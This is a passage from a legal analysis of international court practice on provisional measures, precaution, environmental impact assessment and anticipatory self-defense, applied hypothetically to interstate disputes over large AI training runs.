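The Court never assessed the evidence. Sudan and the UAE had both joined the Genocide Convention, but the UAE had entered a reservation to Article IX, the clause that lets the ICJ decide disputes about the treaty. As the law firm Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Sudan v. UAE* explains, the judges held by 14 votes to 2 that they therefore lacked even prima facie jurisdiction. By 9 votes to 7, they also removed the case from their list because it was certain that they could never decide it. The UAE was still barred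 from taking part in genocide, but the reservation prevented the ICJ from judging whether it had. If a state joined an AI treaty with a similar reservation, the Court would likewise be unable to hear a case against it under that treaty, however alarming the evidence.

The Court's finding of prima facie jurisdiction can also turn out to be wrong. In March 2022 the Court ordered Russia to suspend its invasion of Ukraine, after Ukraine argued that Russia had used a false accusation of genocide as a pretext. In February 2024 it decided that it had no jurisdiction over the main claims about the invasion. Beamguard, in *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads*, thinks that such reversals expose the Court to the charge that states use interim orders for political effect, and recommends that it always require the applicant to show that a violation is plausible. That stricter test might not have prevented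 this reversal, because the claims failed on jurisdiction.

### How often requests succeed

Saengkrai and Yüksel collected every request up to the end of 2024. Before *LaGrand*, the Court ordered at least one measure in 13 of the 33 cases in which a state asked for any. Since then it has done so in 18 of 27. But states now ask for about twice as many measures per case, and they rarely get exactly what they ask for. Of the 252 measures requested over the whole period, the Court granted 38 in full and 67 in part, and rejected 135.

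After 2001, the estimated chance that the Court would reject a given measure rose by about 30 percentage points in disputes that involved neither armed hostilities nor an imminent threat to human life. There was no clear change in cases about threats to life outside armed conflict. These are correlations, and some of the rise in refusals may come from states asking for too much. Still, they suggest that a state complaining about AI training would have a better chance of getting an order if it could show a threat to people's lives as well as a breach of a computing limit. That would require evidence about what the model could do, which outsiders may not have.

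The Court has since rejected requests from Sudan and Equatorial Guinea, both in 2025. By late August 2026, *Provisional Measures*, the running list of posts on the subject at the blog EJIL: Talk!, showed no new ICJ order from 2026.

### What happens when a state disobeys

States have complied with about half of the Court's interim orders since *LaGrand*, and the rate is falling, according to research that Beamguard cites. This figure is rough because compliance with many orders is hard to check. States can easily disagree, for example, about what a duty to "take all measures within its power" requires. Even the Court's most specific order on Gaza, in May 2024, was ambiguous. Global Issues' *Gaza* (2024) reported that the order required Israel to end its military operations in Rafah immediately, but several judges read it as banning only operations that could bring about the physical destruction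 of the Palestinian group there. Israel continued its offensive after the order.

The ICJ cannot enforce an order, but it can later find that a state broke one. In its 2024 judgment on Ukraine's claims, it held that Russia had violated the 2017 order by keeping the ban on the Mejlis, even though Ukraine had not proved that the ban was discriminatory. Saengkrai and Yüksel point out that this in effect lowers the standard of proof. A state can obtain an order by showing a plausible right at imminent risk, and if the respondent ignores the order, the Court can hold it responsible without proof of the original accusation. A government that disobeyed an order to pause a training run could be held responsible for disobeying even if the run turned out to be lawful.

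The penalty for breaching an order is usually only a declaration. Nicaragua broke a 2011 order about disputed border territory, which forced Costa Rica to return to the Court for another order. The Court acknowledged the breach but, over the objection of four judges, refused to make Nicaragua pay the costs of the extra proceedings.

Monitoring has improved somewhat. Since 2020 the Court has been able to appoint three of its judges to check how states carry out an order. In December 2025 it amended its rules so that compliance reports normally become public. Myanmar's reports, required every six months, were among the first the Court published.

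In its final judgment in November 2026, the Court found that Myanmar had violated its duty under the 2020 order to preserve evidence and prevent its destruction, according to *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar*, a summary by the IIMM, the UN mechanism that gathered evidence on the case. An AI case might depend even more on such a duty, because a developer can delete training logs in moments. But the finding against Myanmar came almost seven years after the order, too late to recover any lost evidence.

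A mistaken request carries little financial risk for the state that makes it. The ICJ has never penalised a state for requesting an order and failing to get it. If a state obtains an order and then loses the case, it is unclear whether the other side can claim compensation for the time it spent complying. A country that had paused a lawful AI training run for several years under such an order might have to bear the whole loss.

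## Can scientific uncertainty justify an urgent order?

The ICJ orders provisional measures only if there is a real and imminent risk of harm to a party's rights. A state will struggle to show this risk if scientists disagree about whether the harm will happen. The leading case on this problem is a fishing dispute that came before the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), which hears cases under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

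### A quota and an experiment

Southern bluefin tuna is a migratory fish that Australia, Japan and New Zealand catch. In 1989 the three countries agreed to limit their total catch to 11,750 tonnes a year. Japan could take 6,065 tonnes, Australia 5,265 and New Zealand 420. They reaffirmed these quotas after signing a conservation treaty in 1993, and the treaty's commission could change them only by unanimous vote. Japan believed the stock was recovering and wanted to catch more. Australia and New Zealand saw no recovery and refused, so the old quotas stayed in place.

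In 1998 Japan began to catch tuna beyond its quota under what it called an experimental fishing programme, arguing that it needed the data to judge how well the stock could recover. After a pilot that year, it planned annual rounds from 1999 to 2001. Australia and New Zealand had not consented, and in July 1999 they started arbitration against Japan for failing to conserve the stock and to cooperate with them. Forming an arbitral tribunal takes months, so on July 30 they asked ITLOS to stop the experiment in the meantime. ITLOS ruled four weeks later, on August 27.

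### What Article 290 allows

Article 290 of the Convention lets a court order provisional measures either to preserve the parties' rights, as at the ICJ, or "to prevent serious harm to the marine environment", a purpose not found in the ICJ's Statute. In ITLOS's *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases* (1999), the judges treated the conservation of fish as part of protecting that environment, so damage to the tuna stock could count as serious harm.

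Serious harm is also a lower standard than irreparable harm. In *Separate Opinion of Judge Laing*, Laing inferred that the tribunal had deliberately avoided the ICJ's irreparability test, which he considered too strict for the variety of disputes that arise at sea.

Under the article, a court can act only if a party asks it to, and only after hearing both sides. When ITLOS acts in place of an arbitral tribunal that has not yet been formed, it must also find that the tribunal would have prima facie jurisdiction and that the situation is urgent.

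### From uncertainty to an order

The judges began with the undisputed fact that the stock was severely depleted and at its lowest level in history. But according to Laing, the scientists contradicted each other on the future number of breeding fish, the rate at which young fish were joining the stock and the effect of Japan's extra catch.

The tribunal gave its reasoning in four short paragraphs of the order. The judges held that the three countries should act with "prudence and caution" to prevent serious harm to the stock (para. 77) and urged them to work with the other participants in the fishery (para. 78). They found that it was scientifically uncertain what conservation required, and noted that the parties disagreed about whether their existing measures had helped (para. 79).

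The decisive step is in paragraph 80, where the judges acknowledged that they could not "conclusively assess the scientific evidence" but concluded that urgent measures were needed to preserve the parties' rights and avert further deterioration of the stock. They did not find that the experiment would damage the stock, or even that it probably would.

The tribunal's order looks like an application of the precautionary approach, the idea that scientific uncertainty about serious harm is no reason to delay preventing it. But the Convention does not expressly require precaution, as *Precautionary Principle/Approach and the United Nations Convention* points out, and the judges did not adopt the term in their reasoning. Australia and New Zealand had asked the tribunal to order all parties to follow the "precautionary principle", but it did not do so. Judge Laing still thought it evident that the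 tribunal had taken a precautionary approach. He preferred "approach" to "principle" because it leaves more flexibility.

A more modest reading is that the judges only held three countries to the last quotas they had agreed. The order fits this reading well, since it let them keep catching 11,750 tonnes a year from a stock at its historical low.

### What the tribunal ordered

Twenty-two judges voted on six measures.

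| Measure | Vote |
|---|---|
| Keep annual catches within the last agreed quotas, taking the 1999 experimental catch into account for 1999 and 2000 | 18–4 |
| Do no experimental fishing unless the other parties agree or the catch counts against the quota | 20–2 |
| Do nothing that might aggravate or extend the dispute | 20–2 |
| Do nothing that might prejudice the carrying out of the arbitral tribunal's decision | 20–2 |
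| Resume negotiations without delay | 21–1 |
| Make further efforts to reach agreement with others who fish for this tuna | 20–2 |

The measures applied to all three countries, although only Japan had run an experiment. They were to last until the arbitral tribunal's decision, unless that tribunal changed or revoked them earlier. Each country had to report on its compliance by October 6.

Australia and New Zealand had asked that Japan also give up quota for the fish it took in the 1998 pilot, but the tribunal did not order this. Japan had proposed six months of negotiations, after which independent scientists would settle whatever remained in dispute. The tribunal did not order the referral to scientists either.

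Ivan Shearer, the judge Australia and New Zealand jointly appointed for the case, wanted a tougher order. In *Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Shearer* (1999), he argued that the tribunal should have found Japan prima facie in breach of its obligations and ordered Japan alone to suspend the programme. He thought his colleagues had behaved more like "an agency of diplomacy" than a court.

### How a slow decline can be urgent

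The arbitral tribunal would probably be able to order its own measures within months, and Judge Tullio Treves accepted that the stock was unlikely to collapse before then. In *Separate Opinion of Judge Treves* (1999), he nevertheless considered the matter urgent because the trend towards collapse had to be stopped. He reasoned that each further step in the decline was serious harm because it added to all the earlier ones. For example, if a stock could survive ten more bad years, no single year would be an emergency, but a court that waited until the tenth would be too late to prevent the collapse.

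This argument assumes that the stock was still declining, which the parties disputed. Treves therefore thought the case met the urgency requirement only if the judges took a precautionary approach to urgency itself, and he regretted that the order did not say so. He didn't think the judges needed to decide whether customary international law requires precaution. Provisional measures exist to keep the facts from changing before the final decision, so in his view they are precautionary by nature. He noted that in Italian they are called *misure cautelari*.

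Laing reached a similar result with a shorter argument. He agreed with Australia's counsel that the activity has to be imminent, but the harm does not. It did not matter that fish remained if the fishing was likely to make them disappear later. On this view, a court could treat an AI training run due to finish in three weeks as urgent even if the model was unlikely to hurt anyone for years.

### The dissents

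Judge Budislav Vukas voted against every measure. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Vukas* (1999), he pointed out that Japan's 1999 round would end by August 31, four days after the order, with only about a hundred tonnes left to catch. He expected the arbitral tribunal to be in place before the end of the year, and the evidence had not convinced him that the next few months would be decisive for the stock. He was even less convinced by the behaviour of the fishing countries, since none of them, including Australia and New Zealand, planned to reduce its regular catch.

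The majority had noted that Japan made no promise about experiments after 1999. That is only a partial answer, because the next round was not due until 2000, when the arbitral tribunal could have dealt with it. The order did have a more immediate effect, because commercial fishing would continue through the rest of 1999 and Japan now had to count its experimental catch against its ordinary quota.

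Three other judges joined Vukas in opposing the catch limits. Gudmundur Eiriksson supported them and objected only to the two broadest measures. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Eiriksson* (1999), he argued that a court should not impose a binding duty so vague that a state can't tell whether a planned action would violate it. His example was a country closing its ports to another party's fishing vessels, which might or might not count as aggravating the dispute.

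### The order lapses

In August 2000 the arbitral tribunal decided that it had no jurisdiction and revoked the measures. The 1993 tuna treaty allowed a dispute to go to the ICJ or to arbitration only if all parties to the dispute consented, and the arbitrators concluded that this ruled out compulsory arbitration under the Law of the Sea Convention. Japan had also relied on the 1993 treaty's procedure at ITLOS, but the judges there needed to find only that the arbitrators had prima facie jurisdiction. Shearer had gone further and called the arbitrators' jurisdiction clearly established.

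The binding order restricted Japan's fishing for more than eleven months before the arbitrators found that they had no power to decide the case. They never ruled on whether the experiment was lawful or had harmed the stock. Article 290 does not provide for compensation when a court revokes its measures, so Japan had to bear its losses. The order also made it harder to study the scientific uncertainty that had justified it. Japan had presented the experiment as a way to find out whether the stock could recover, but it could continue its research only with the other parties' consent or by giving up some of its ordinary catch.

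This drawback was arguably acceptable because wrongly restraining Japan would deprive it of only some fish and some data, while wrongly letting the fishing continue might contribute to a collapse that no later judgment could undo. The balance would be less clear for AI. A long pause in training could harm a country far more than losing a season's extra tuna, but the harm from letting training continue might also be far greater.

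### Ireland and the MOX plant

Two years later, Ireland tried to use precaution to stop a nuclear facility. The United Kingdom had authorised a plant at Sellafield, on the English coast of the Irish Sea, to make mixed oxide (MOX) fuel, which contains plutonium. The plant was due to start around December 20, 2001. Ireland began arbitration and asked ITLOS to suspend the authorisation until an arbitral tribunal could take over the case.

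Ireland argued that the plant, once running, was certain to discharge some radioactive material into the sea, and that starting it was nearly irreversible. It also argued that the precautionary principle required the United Kingdom to prove that the plant would do no harm. The United Kingdom replied that any risk of pollution was "infinitesimally small" and that Ireland had not proved otherwise. It also said that reversing the start-up would be difficult and expensive, but possible.

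In *The MOX Plant Case* (2001), ITLOS refused to stop the plant. It held that measures were urgent if serious harm, or action prejudicial to a party's rights, was likely before the arbitral tribunal was formed, and it did not find the requested measures urgent for that short period. It did not say whether precaution reversed the burden of proof. It recorded British assurances that the plant would cause no additional sea transports of radioactive material and would export no fuel before October 2002.

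The order doesn't explain why Ireland failed where Australia and New Zealand had succeeded, but the cases differ in ways that probably mattered. Japan accepted that the tuna stock was in serious trouble, whereas the United Kingdom denied that its plant posed any serious danger. The British assurances also covered the waiting period, while Japan had made no promises beyond August 1999. And in the tuna case the judges could use quotas that all three countries had once accepted, but Ireland and the United Kingdom had never agreed on a level of discharge from the new plant. Precaution seems to have helped the applicants when both sides accepted that there was a serious danger and only its extent was uncertain, whereas Ireland needed it to succeed even though the two sides disagreed about whether any serious danger existed.

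The plant could still open on schedule, but the judges unanimously ordered Ireland and the United Kingdom to begin consultations at once, share further information on the possible consequences for the Irish Sea, monitor the risks and, where appropriate, devise measures against pollution. They called cooperation a fundamental principle in preventing marine pollution and held that "prudence and caution" required the two countries to exchange information about the plant.

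In a dispute over AI, a court could use an order of this kind to require the host government to share information about a training run, even if the court was not ready to halt the run. It would need a legal basis, such as a duty to cooperate under the AI treaty.

### Doubt about the harm and doubt about the conduct

Japan never denied that it was fishing. It had announced the programme and defended it in court, and Shearer considered it proven that Japan had exceeded its quota for two years without the others' consent. The judges were uncertain only about how much damage the extra fishing would do and what would conserve the stock, and they did not let that uncertainty prevent an order.

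If Japan had instead denied any extra fishing, and Australia had only satellite images of unidentified ships, the judges would have had to decide whether the evidence connected those ships to Japan. Nothing in the four paragraphs suggests that they would have accepted weaker evidence of that connection. The MOX case does not address this question either, because the United Kingdom openly planned to run the plant.

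The tuna case would therefore be most useful against a government that admits to a large training run but insists that the model is safe. A state seeking a pause could argue that the judges need not settle the scientific dispute first, although the MOX case suggests that the state would still need some evidence of danger. If the government denies that the run exists, the accusing state first needs evidence that it does. The scale of the possible disaster cannot replace that evidence, because it does not make the run any more likely to exist.

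## Does precaution make a state prove that its activity is safe?

In the MOX Plant case, Ireland argued that precaution required the United Kingdom to prove that its plant was harmless, but ITLOS did not decide the point. Nine years later, in a dispute over a pulp mill, the ICJ held that a precautionary approach might be relevant to interpreting the treaty at issue but did not reverse the burden of proof.

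The mildest version of precaution is in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN environmental summit in 1992. Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". A government can still decline to act because a measure costs too much or because the possible damage is minor.

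A stronger version of the precautionary principle requires a government to act when there are signs of danger, even if the science is unsettled. The strongest version puts the burden of proof on the operator of an activity, who has to stop unless they can show that it is safe.

Suppose a company plans a huge training run and experts disagree about whether the model will be dangerous. Under the Rio wording, the company's government can't put off regulation merely because the experts disagree. Under a duty to act, the government must address the risk, perhaps by ordering tests. With a reversed burden of proof, the company can't start until it has shown that the model will be safe, which may be impossible before anyone has trained it.

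### The mill on the River Uruguay

In 2005 Uruguay authorised one of the world's largest pulp mills on its bank of the River Uruguay, which forms the border with Argentina. Argentina failed to get an interim order against the project in 2006. The mill began operating in November 2007, according to *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (Payne 2010). Argentina argued that a 1975 treaty on the river took a precautionary approach, so that Uruguay had to prove the mill harmless, or at least that both countries carried the burden of proof equally. Uruguay replied that only an explicit treaty provision could reverse the burden.

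In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), the ICJ rejected both of Argentina's arguments. It kept the usual rule that the party asserting a fact must prove it (para. 162). The Court said that precaution may be relevant to interpreting and applying the treaty, but that it does not reverse the burden of proof (para. 164). It still expected a respondent to cooperate by providing any evidence it has that could help the Court (para. 163).

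Argentina therefore had to show that the mill was polluting the river more than the treaty allowed. The two governments disagreed about how well the river would dilute the waste. Argentina's experts used a three-dimensional model of the river's flow, while the mill's owner had used a two-dimensional one. The judges saw no need to choose between the models. A joint river commission had set limits on pollutants, and Argentina had not established that the mill exceeded them, so the judges could not find that Uruguay had broken its duty to protect the river. If the burden had been reversed, Uruguay would have had to show that the mill stayed within the limits.

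Uruguay did lose on procedure, because it had not cooperated properly with Argentina and the commission while planning the mill. Argentina wanted the mill dismantled, but the Court held that its finding of a breach was remedy enough, and the mill kept running.

Critics thought the Court had done too little with precaution. In *The International Court of Justice's Judgement of 20 April 2010*, Maljean-Dubois and Richard (2017) welcome what the judges said about due diligence and impact assessment but find their reading of the duty to prevent harm restrictive. In *Separate opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade*, the judge, who had voted with the majority, went further than his colleagues by treating precaution as a general principle of international environmental law.

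The ruling concerns the burden of proof between two states in court. A government can still make its own companies prove that a product is safe before granting a licence, as medicines regulators do. States can also agree to such a rule by treaty. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues would partly do this by requiring developers to get written approval before a mid-sized training run.

### A duty to look first

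The International Court of Justice refused to make Uruguay prove that its mill was safe, but it held that a state must study the possible effects of such a project in advance. It found that states had accepted environmental impact assessments so widely that general international law may now require one wherever an industrial project risks significant harm across a border (para. 204), even if the two states have no treaty on the subject. Uruguay had this duty even though a private company was building the mill.

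The Court explained the duty more fully in *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2015), a judgment on two joined cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. Before starting an activity that could harm another state's environment, a state must find out whether the activity risks significant cross-border harm. If it does, the state must carry out a full impact assessment before work begins; if not, it need not go further. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state planning the activity must notify the one that could be harmed and consult it in good faith, where this is necessary to decide how to prevent or reduce the harm.

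Nicaragua passed this test for its dredging of the San Juan River. Costa Rica feared that the dredging would reduce the flow of another river and damage a wetland. But a 2006 Nicaraguan study had predicted no significant effect on the flow, and experts for both countries later agreed. The Court found no risk of significant harm, so Nicaragua did not have to carry out a full assessment.

Costa Rica failed the test when it built a road of nearly 160 kilometres, more than 100 of them along the San Juan River. About half of the riverside stretch lay within 100 metres of the bank, and in places the road came within five metres. The route crossed slopes and former forest near internationally protected wetlands, in a region with hurricanes and earthquakes. The judges concluded from these facts that the project had carried a risk of significant harm from the start, because soil could wash into the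 river.

Costa Rica's lawyers said that the government had made a preliminary assessment and found no serious risk, but they produced no evidence of that assessment. They also pointed to later studies, including a long environmental report from 2013. The Court replied that an assessment has to come before the work, and the 2013 report came about three years after construction began.

Costa Rica's remaining defence was that a border conflict with Nicaragua had created an emergency, and that the road would help people evacuate. The judges rejected this because the road would take years to finish and the government had declared the emergency only after work had started. They left open whether a real emergency could excuse a state from the duty. A government that skipped safety checks because a rival was about to finish a more powerful AI model would probably also argue that it faced an emergency.

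Nicaragua could not prove that the road had done significant harm. Its experts estimated that the road added 190,000 to 250,000 tonnes of sediment to the river each year, while Costa Rica put the figure at 75,000. Costa Rica estimated that the river carried more than 12 million tonnes a year in total, so even on Nicaragua's figures the road contributed at most 2 percent. Nicaragua argued that any damage large enough to measure was significant, but the Court disagreed.

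The judges nevertheless held unanimously that Costa Rica had broken international law by building without an assessment.

### What a missing assessment can prove

Nicaragua won its claim that Costa Rica should have assessed the road's environmental impact before building it, without establishing how much sediment had reached the river. The road's size and closeness to the river were enough to show the risk, and Costa Rica could produce no assessment from before construction. Costa Rica did not have to prove that the road was safe, but it did need evidence that it had assessed the risk beforehand, which is as close as the Court came to making it prove anything about the project.

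If the same duty applied to AI, a state could invoke it against a government that admits to a large training run but has no record of anyone evaluating the danger beforehand. The accusing state would have to show that the run carried a risk of significant harm across borders, but not that the model had hurt anyone or ever would. Showing that risk could be difficult because nobody can tell exactly what a model will be able to do from the size of its training run. The risk that a road will pollute a river beside it is easier to show, since judges can see it from a map. The most persuasive evidence about an AI model might be the developer's own tests of earlier models, if the accusing state could obtain them.

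The duty is also easy to satisfy formally. In the pulp mill case, the Court found that general international law does not specify what an assessment must contain, so each state decides, taking into account the project's size and likely effects (para. 205). The state must take care over the assessment and, where necessary, monitor the project once it is running. A government that wanted to protect its AI industry could still set easy tests and cite the results.

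The remedy for failing to carry out an assessment is also weak. Costa Rica paid no compensation for the missing assessment and did not have to restore the riverbank, because Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. The Court also refused to order Costa Rica to assess its future projects in the area, since it assumed that the government would obey the law. A similar ruling on an AI model would give the complaining state little protection if the model were already in use.

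### Precaution as part of due diligence

Since 2011, international judges have moved beyond the Rio wording towards a duty to act. They have done this mostly in advisory opinions, in which a court answers a legal question without deciding a dispute. These opinions are not binding, but governments and later courts take them seriously.

A company that mines the deep seabed beyond any country's territory needs a state to sponsor it. *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), by a chamber of ITLOS, explains what the sponsor must do. Mining regulations already made Principle 15 of the non-binding Rio Declaration a legal obligation for sponsoring states. The chamber added that precaution would be part of their duty of due diligence even without those regulations. This duty applies when the scientific evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible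 indications of potential risks" (para. 131), and a state that disregards those risks breaches it.

The threshold sounds like the plausibility condition for provisional measures, except that the danger, rather than a legal right, must be plausible. The chamber also found this link between precaution and due diligence implicit in the 1999 bluefin tuna order.

Due diligence requires a state to try to prevent harm, but not to succeed every time. In an opinion on climate change, ITLOS (2024) explained that a state must have suitable laws, administrative procedures and a way to enforce them, and must watch closely enough to make the system work (para. 235). If it does all this and a private company still pollutes the sea, the pollution alone does not make the state responsible. The standard is higher for riskier activities, and risk depends on both the probability and the severity of the possible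 harm. The tribunal therefore set a stringent standard for greenhouse gases. It also held that states must apply the precautionary approach even if the evidence about the probability and severity of harm is insufficient (para. 242).

This last point was not seriously tested, because the tribunal considered the danger from climate change well established. A case in which serious scientists deny any danger would be much harder.

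In July 2025 the ICJ gave its own opinion on climate change, which also linked precaution to due diligence. According to the American Society of International Law, the judges agreed unanimously that states have binding duties to protect the climate under several bodies of law, and only four of the Court's earlier advisory opinions had been unanimous. *Climate*, a summary by the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), reports that these duties include preventing significant damage to the environment and cooperating in good faith. The Court also held that states owe the duty to prevent harm to the international community as a whole, according to *A landmark climate verdict* by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. So a country may have a legal interest in another's emissions even if it cannot trace its own losses to them.

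None of these opinions reverses the burden of proof. A state that accuses another of carelessness must still show that there were plausible signs of danger and that the other state ignored them. But this is much easier than proving that the activity is dangerous.

### Must states already regulate dangerous AI?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that these ideas already oblige states to regulate AI that could cause human extinction, without any new treaty. They accept that scientists disagree about how likely extinction is, and cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of the AI researchers who responded thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They argue that uncertainty can't justify waiting, because the probability is not zero and extinction is irreversible.

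They argue that precaution is a general principle of international law that has grown to cover any threat to humanity's existence. They use it to interpret the right to life in human rights law, a right that obliges governments to protect people as well as not to kill them. They conclude that the principle and the right together require governments to regulate before the danger is certain. Existing laws such as the European Union's AI Act, they say, address narrower problems but not the risk of extinction.

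The first part is open to doubt. A rule becomes customary law, which generally binds states without a treaty, when states widely follow it and accept that they are legally obliged to. In 2011 the ITLOS chamber found only that the growing number of treaties containing precaution had "initiated a trend" towards customary status (para. 135). It went much further on impact assessments, calling them a general obligation under customary law. Druzin and colleagues partly avoid this problem by relying on a general principle, which is a source of law separate from custom. But the ICJ has not endorsed that view either, and in 2010 it said only that precaution might be relevant to interpreting a treaty.

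It is also unclear whether precaution applies outside environmental law. Principle 15 begins with the aim of protecting the environment, and even Cançado Trindade called precaution a principle of environmental law. EJIL: Talk!'s *Stringent Due Diligence Duties of Cooperation and Assistance to Climate Vulnerable States* reports that in 2024 ITLOS found precaution implicit in the idea of marine pollution, which includes potential harm. That reasoning depends on the wording of one treaty about the sea. Druzin and colleagues reply that the principle had human-centred origins. It would be odd to require precautions to protect tuna but not people, but a court would need more than this to extend the rule to software.

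Due diligence may be a better basis than precaution. The ICJ traces the duty to prevent environmental harm to the Corfu Channel judgment, which was about naval mines, so the underlying idea was never limited to the environment. If diligence has to increase with the severity of the possible harm, even a low but credible risk of extinction should require a great deal of it. But the Corfu Channel rule covers only other states' rights, and training a model might not violate those rights.

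The argument from the right to life does not need this link to other states, because a government owes the duty to protect life to people under its own jurisdiction, and an extinction would kill them too. Human rights bodies have accepted that a state can violate this duty before anyone dies. However, the European Court's test in the *Osman* case requires a real and immediate risk to a particular person, which fits a death threat better than a disputed forecast about all of humanity. China has signed but never ratified the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, so it is not bound by that treaty's right to life.

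Even if a court accepted the whole argument, the resulting duty to regulate would leave governments wide discretion about how. One government could ban large training runs, while another could allow them after safety tests and claim to have met the same duty. A state relying on this duty alone would struggle to show that another country's training run was unlawful just because it was large.

A duty to regulate at home gives a government no authority over laboratories abroad. The International Court of Justice held in 2015 that the state pursuing a project has the duty to assess it. If that state fails to do so, other states can demand an assessment. But they need a separate justification to break one of their own obligations in response, such as necessity, which Hungary pleaded after abandoning a dam project on the Danube.

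## How close must an attack be before a state may strike first?

The UN Charter ties the right of self-defense to an armed attack, so another state's failure to control a dangerous project does not by itself justify bombing the project. Governments and lawyers have disagreed since 1945 about whether a state may act before an attack begins and, if so, how long before. Much of the argument goes back to Daniel Webster's 1841 letter about Britain's destruction of the steamboat Caroline.

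### The *Caroline*

In December 1837 rebels were fighting British rule in Canada, and American sympathisers were using the steamboat *Caroline* to supply them across the Niagara River. On December 29 a British party crossed to the American shore, seized the boat, set it on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls. Two people died, according to Wright's *Attorney General's speech at the International Institute for Strategic Studies* (2017). The British commander wanted to cut off the rebels' supplies, but the boat was not attacking anyone at the time.

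The quarrel revived when New York arrested a Canadian, Alexander McLeod, for a murder committed during the raid. Britain demanded his release, arguing that the raid had been an official act of self-defense. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, replied in April 1841 that Britain would have to show a "necessity of self-defence" that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

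An instant necessity is one that exists at that moment, and an overwhelming one is too serious to endure. "No choice of means" rules out force if something milder would work, such as asking American officials to detain the boat. "No moment for deliberation" rules it out if there is still time to stop and think. Webster said Britain would have to show, for example, that its men could not have waited for daylight and that holding the boat would not have been enough. Even then, the force used could not exceed what the necessity required.

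Lawyers now call these two requirements necessity and proportionality. Necessity in this sense is separate from the plea of necessity.

The British envoy, Lord Ashburton, accepted Webster's principle in July 1842 but maintained that the raid had satisfied it. He regretted that Britain had not apologised at the time, and Webster let the matter drop, though the two governments never agreed on whether the raid had satisfied the principle.

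Later writers have objected to building a general rule on this exchange. The rebels had already begun fighting, so the raid was arguably a response to an attack in progress, and the correspondence concerned a private armed group rather than a hostile state. States could also lawfully go to war in 1841, so Webster was not describing an exception to a general ban on force. But the war crimes tribunals at Nuremberg and Tokyo cited his test, as Deeks (2015) notes in *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*.

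Another complaint is that people misread the sentence. Wright, who was the UK's Attorney General, quoted Webster as describing a "threatened attack" that was instant and overwhelming. Adil Haque pointed out in Just Security's *The United Kingdom's "Modern Law of Self-Defence"* that Webster's adjectives describe the need to act, not the attack. The difference matters when an attack is hours away but the defender can stop it at any time until the last few minutes, or when an attack is months away but today is the only chance to stop it.

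### "If an armed attack occurs"

Article 51 of the Charter preserves the "inherent right" of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers conclude from the second phrase that a state must wait for the attack. Deeks lists Ian Brownlie, Louis Henkin and Philip Jessup among them. Some states, especially in the Global South, also reject force against attacks that have not yet occurred, as Milanovic points out in Middle East Eye's *Are the US–Israeli strikes on Iran justified under international law?* (2026).

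Their best argument is that an attack is a fairly clear event, while a forecast of one can be an honest mistake or a pretext. They say the Security Council should deal with attacks that are only threatened. A right to strike first could also lead two nervous states to attack each other, each fearing that the other was about to.

A missile already in the air is a hard case for the view that a state must wait until it is attacked. Even Brownlie conceded that a state may sometimes respond to an offensive operation before it has resulted in an attack. The Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein allowed force in such cases once the attacker had committed itself in an apparently irrevocable way, as Thomas Oakley, a retired US military lawyer, recounts in the Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026).

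Deeks thinks only a minority now insists that a state wait to be attacked. Many states and scholars accept force against an imminent attack. They read "inherent" as preserving the right states had before the Charter, including the one Webster described. They also doubt that any government able to prevent an attack would wait for it. Their usual example is June 1967, when Israel destroyed Egypt's air force after Egypt had massed troops on the border and closed the Straits of Tiran. Israel met little criticism at the UN.

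The International Court of Justice has not settled the matter. In its 1986 judgment on US support for armed rebels in Nicaragua, it expressed no view on responses to an imminent attack because neither side had raised the issue.

### The last window of opportunity

The political scientist Michael Doyle, whom Deeks cites, says that hardly any use of force in history has met Webster's test. The test also seems poorly suited to modern threats. Terrorists do not mass on a border, and a state that waits until a nuclear missile is on the launch pad may act too late.

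Some lawyers therefore ask when the defender has to act rather than when the attack will come. Haque gives the example of an armed group that a hostile government is about to send across the border. The defender can strike the group while it is assembled, but not after its members have dispersed. On this reading, the defender may act at the last moment when defense would still work, even if the attacks are some time away.

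Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, proposed a demanding version in 2003, which he restates in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025). The adversary must be irrevocably committed to attacking and able to do so, and the defender must be at its last opportunity to protect itself effectively. If any of these three conditions is missing, Schmitt considers the strike preventive and unlawful unless the Security Council has authorised it.

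Governments have adopted a looser version. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published a set of principles on self-defense against armed groups such as terrorist organisations. Under these principles, whether an attack is imminent depends on how immediate the threat is, how probable the attack is, whether it belongs to a continuing pattern, how much damage it would do, and whether the state could stop it later with less harm to others. The state need not know where the attack will happen or exactly what form it will take, provided it has "a reasonable and objective basis" for believing that one is imminent.

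The United States endorsed these factors in 2016, and the United Kingdom did so in Wright's speech the following January. Wright was discussing attacks by armed groups, and he said it was "absolutely not" British policy that a state may use force to stop a threat from materialising in the first place. But as Haque complained, he never explained whether a state may strike first just because its chance to stop an attack is running out, or whether the attack must also be near.

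The US National Security Strategy of 2002, written a year after the September 11 attacks, went further and reserved a right to use force against grave dangers even when the time and place of an attack were uncertain. The Strategy called this pre-emption, but many lawyers call it preventive self-defense, meaning force against a danger that has not yet become a particular attack. Supporters argue that an enemy's first strike with a nuclear or biological weapon could be so devastating that a state can't safely wait for clear signs of it.

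In 2004, a High-level Panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General rejected the view that a state may use force on its own against a threat that is not imminent. It accepted that a state may act alone against an imminent attack if nothing else would stop it and the response is proportionate. The Panel said a government with good evidence of a more distant danger should take it to the Security Council, which can authorise preventive force. This is less helpful when the dangerous state, or its ally, has a veto.

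### How soon and how sure

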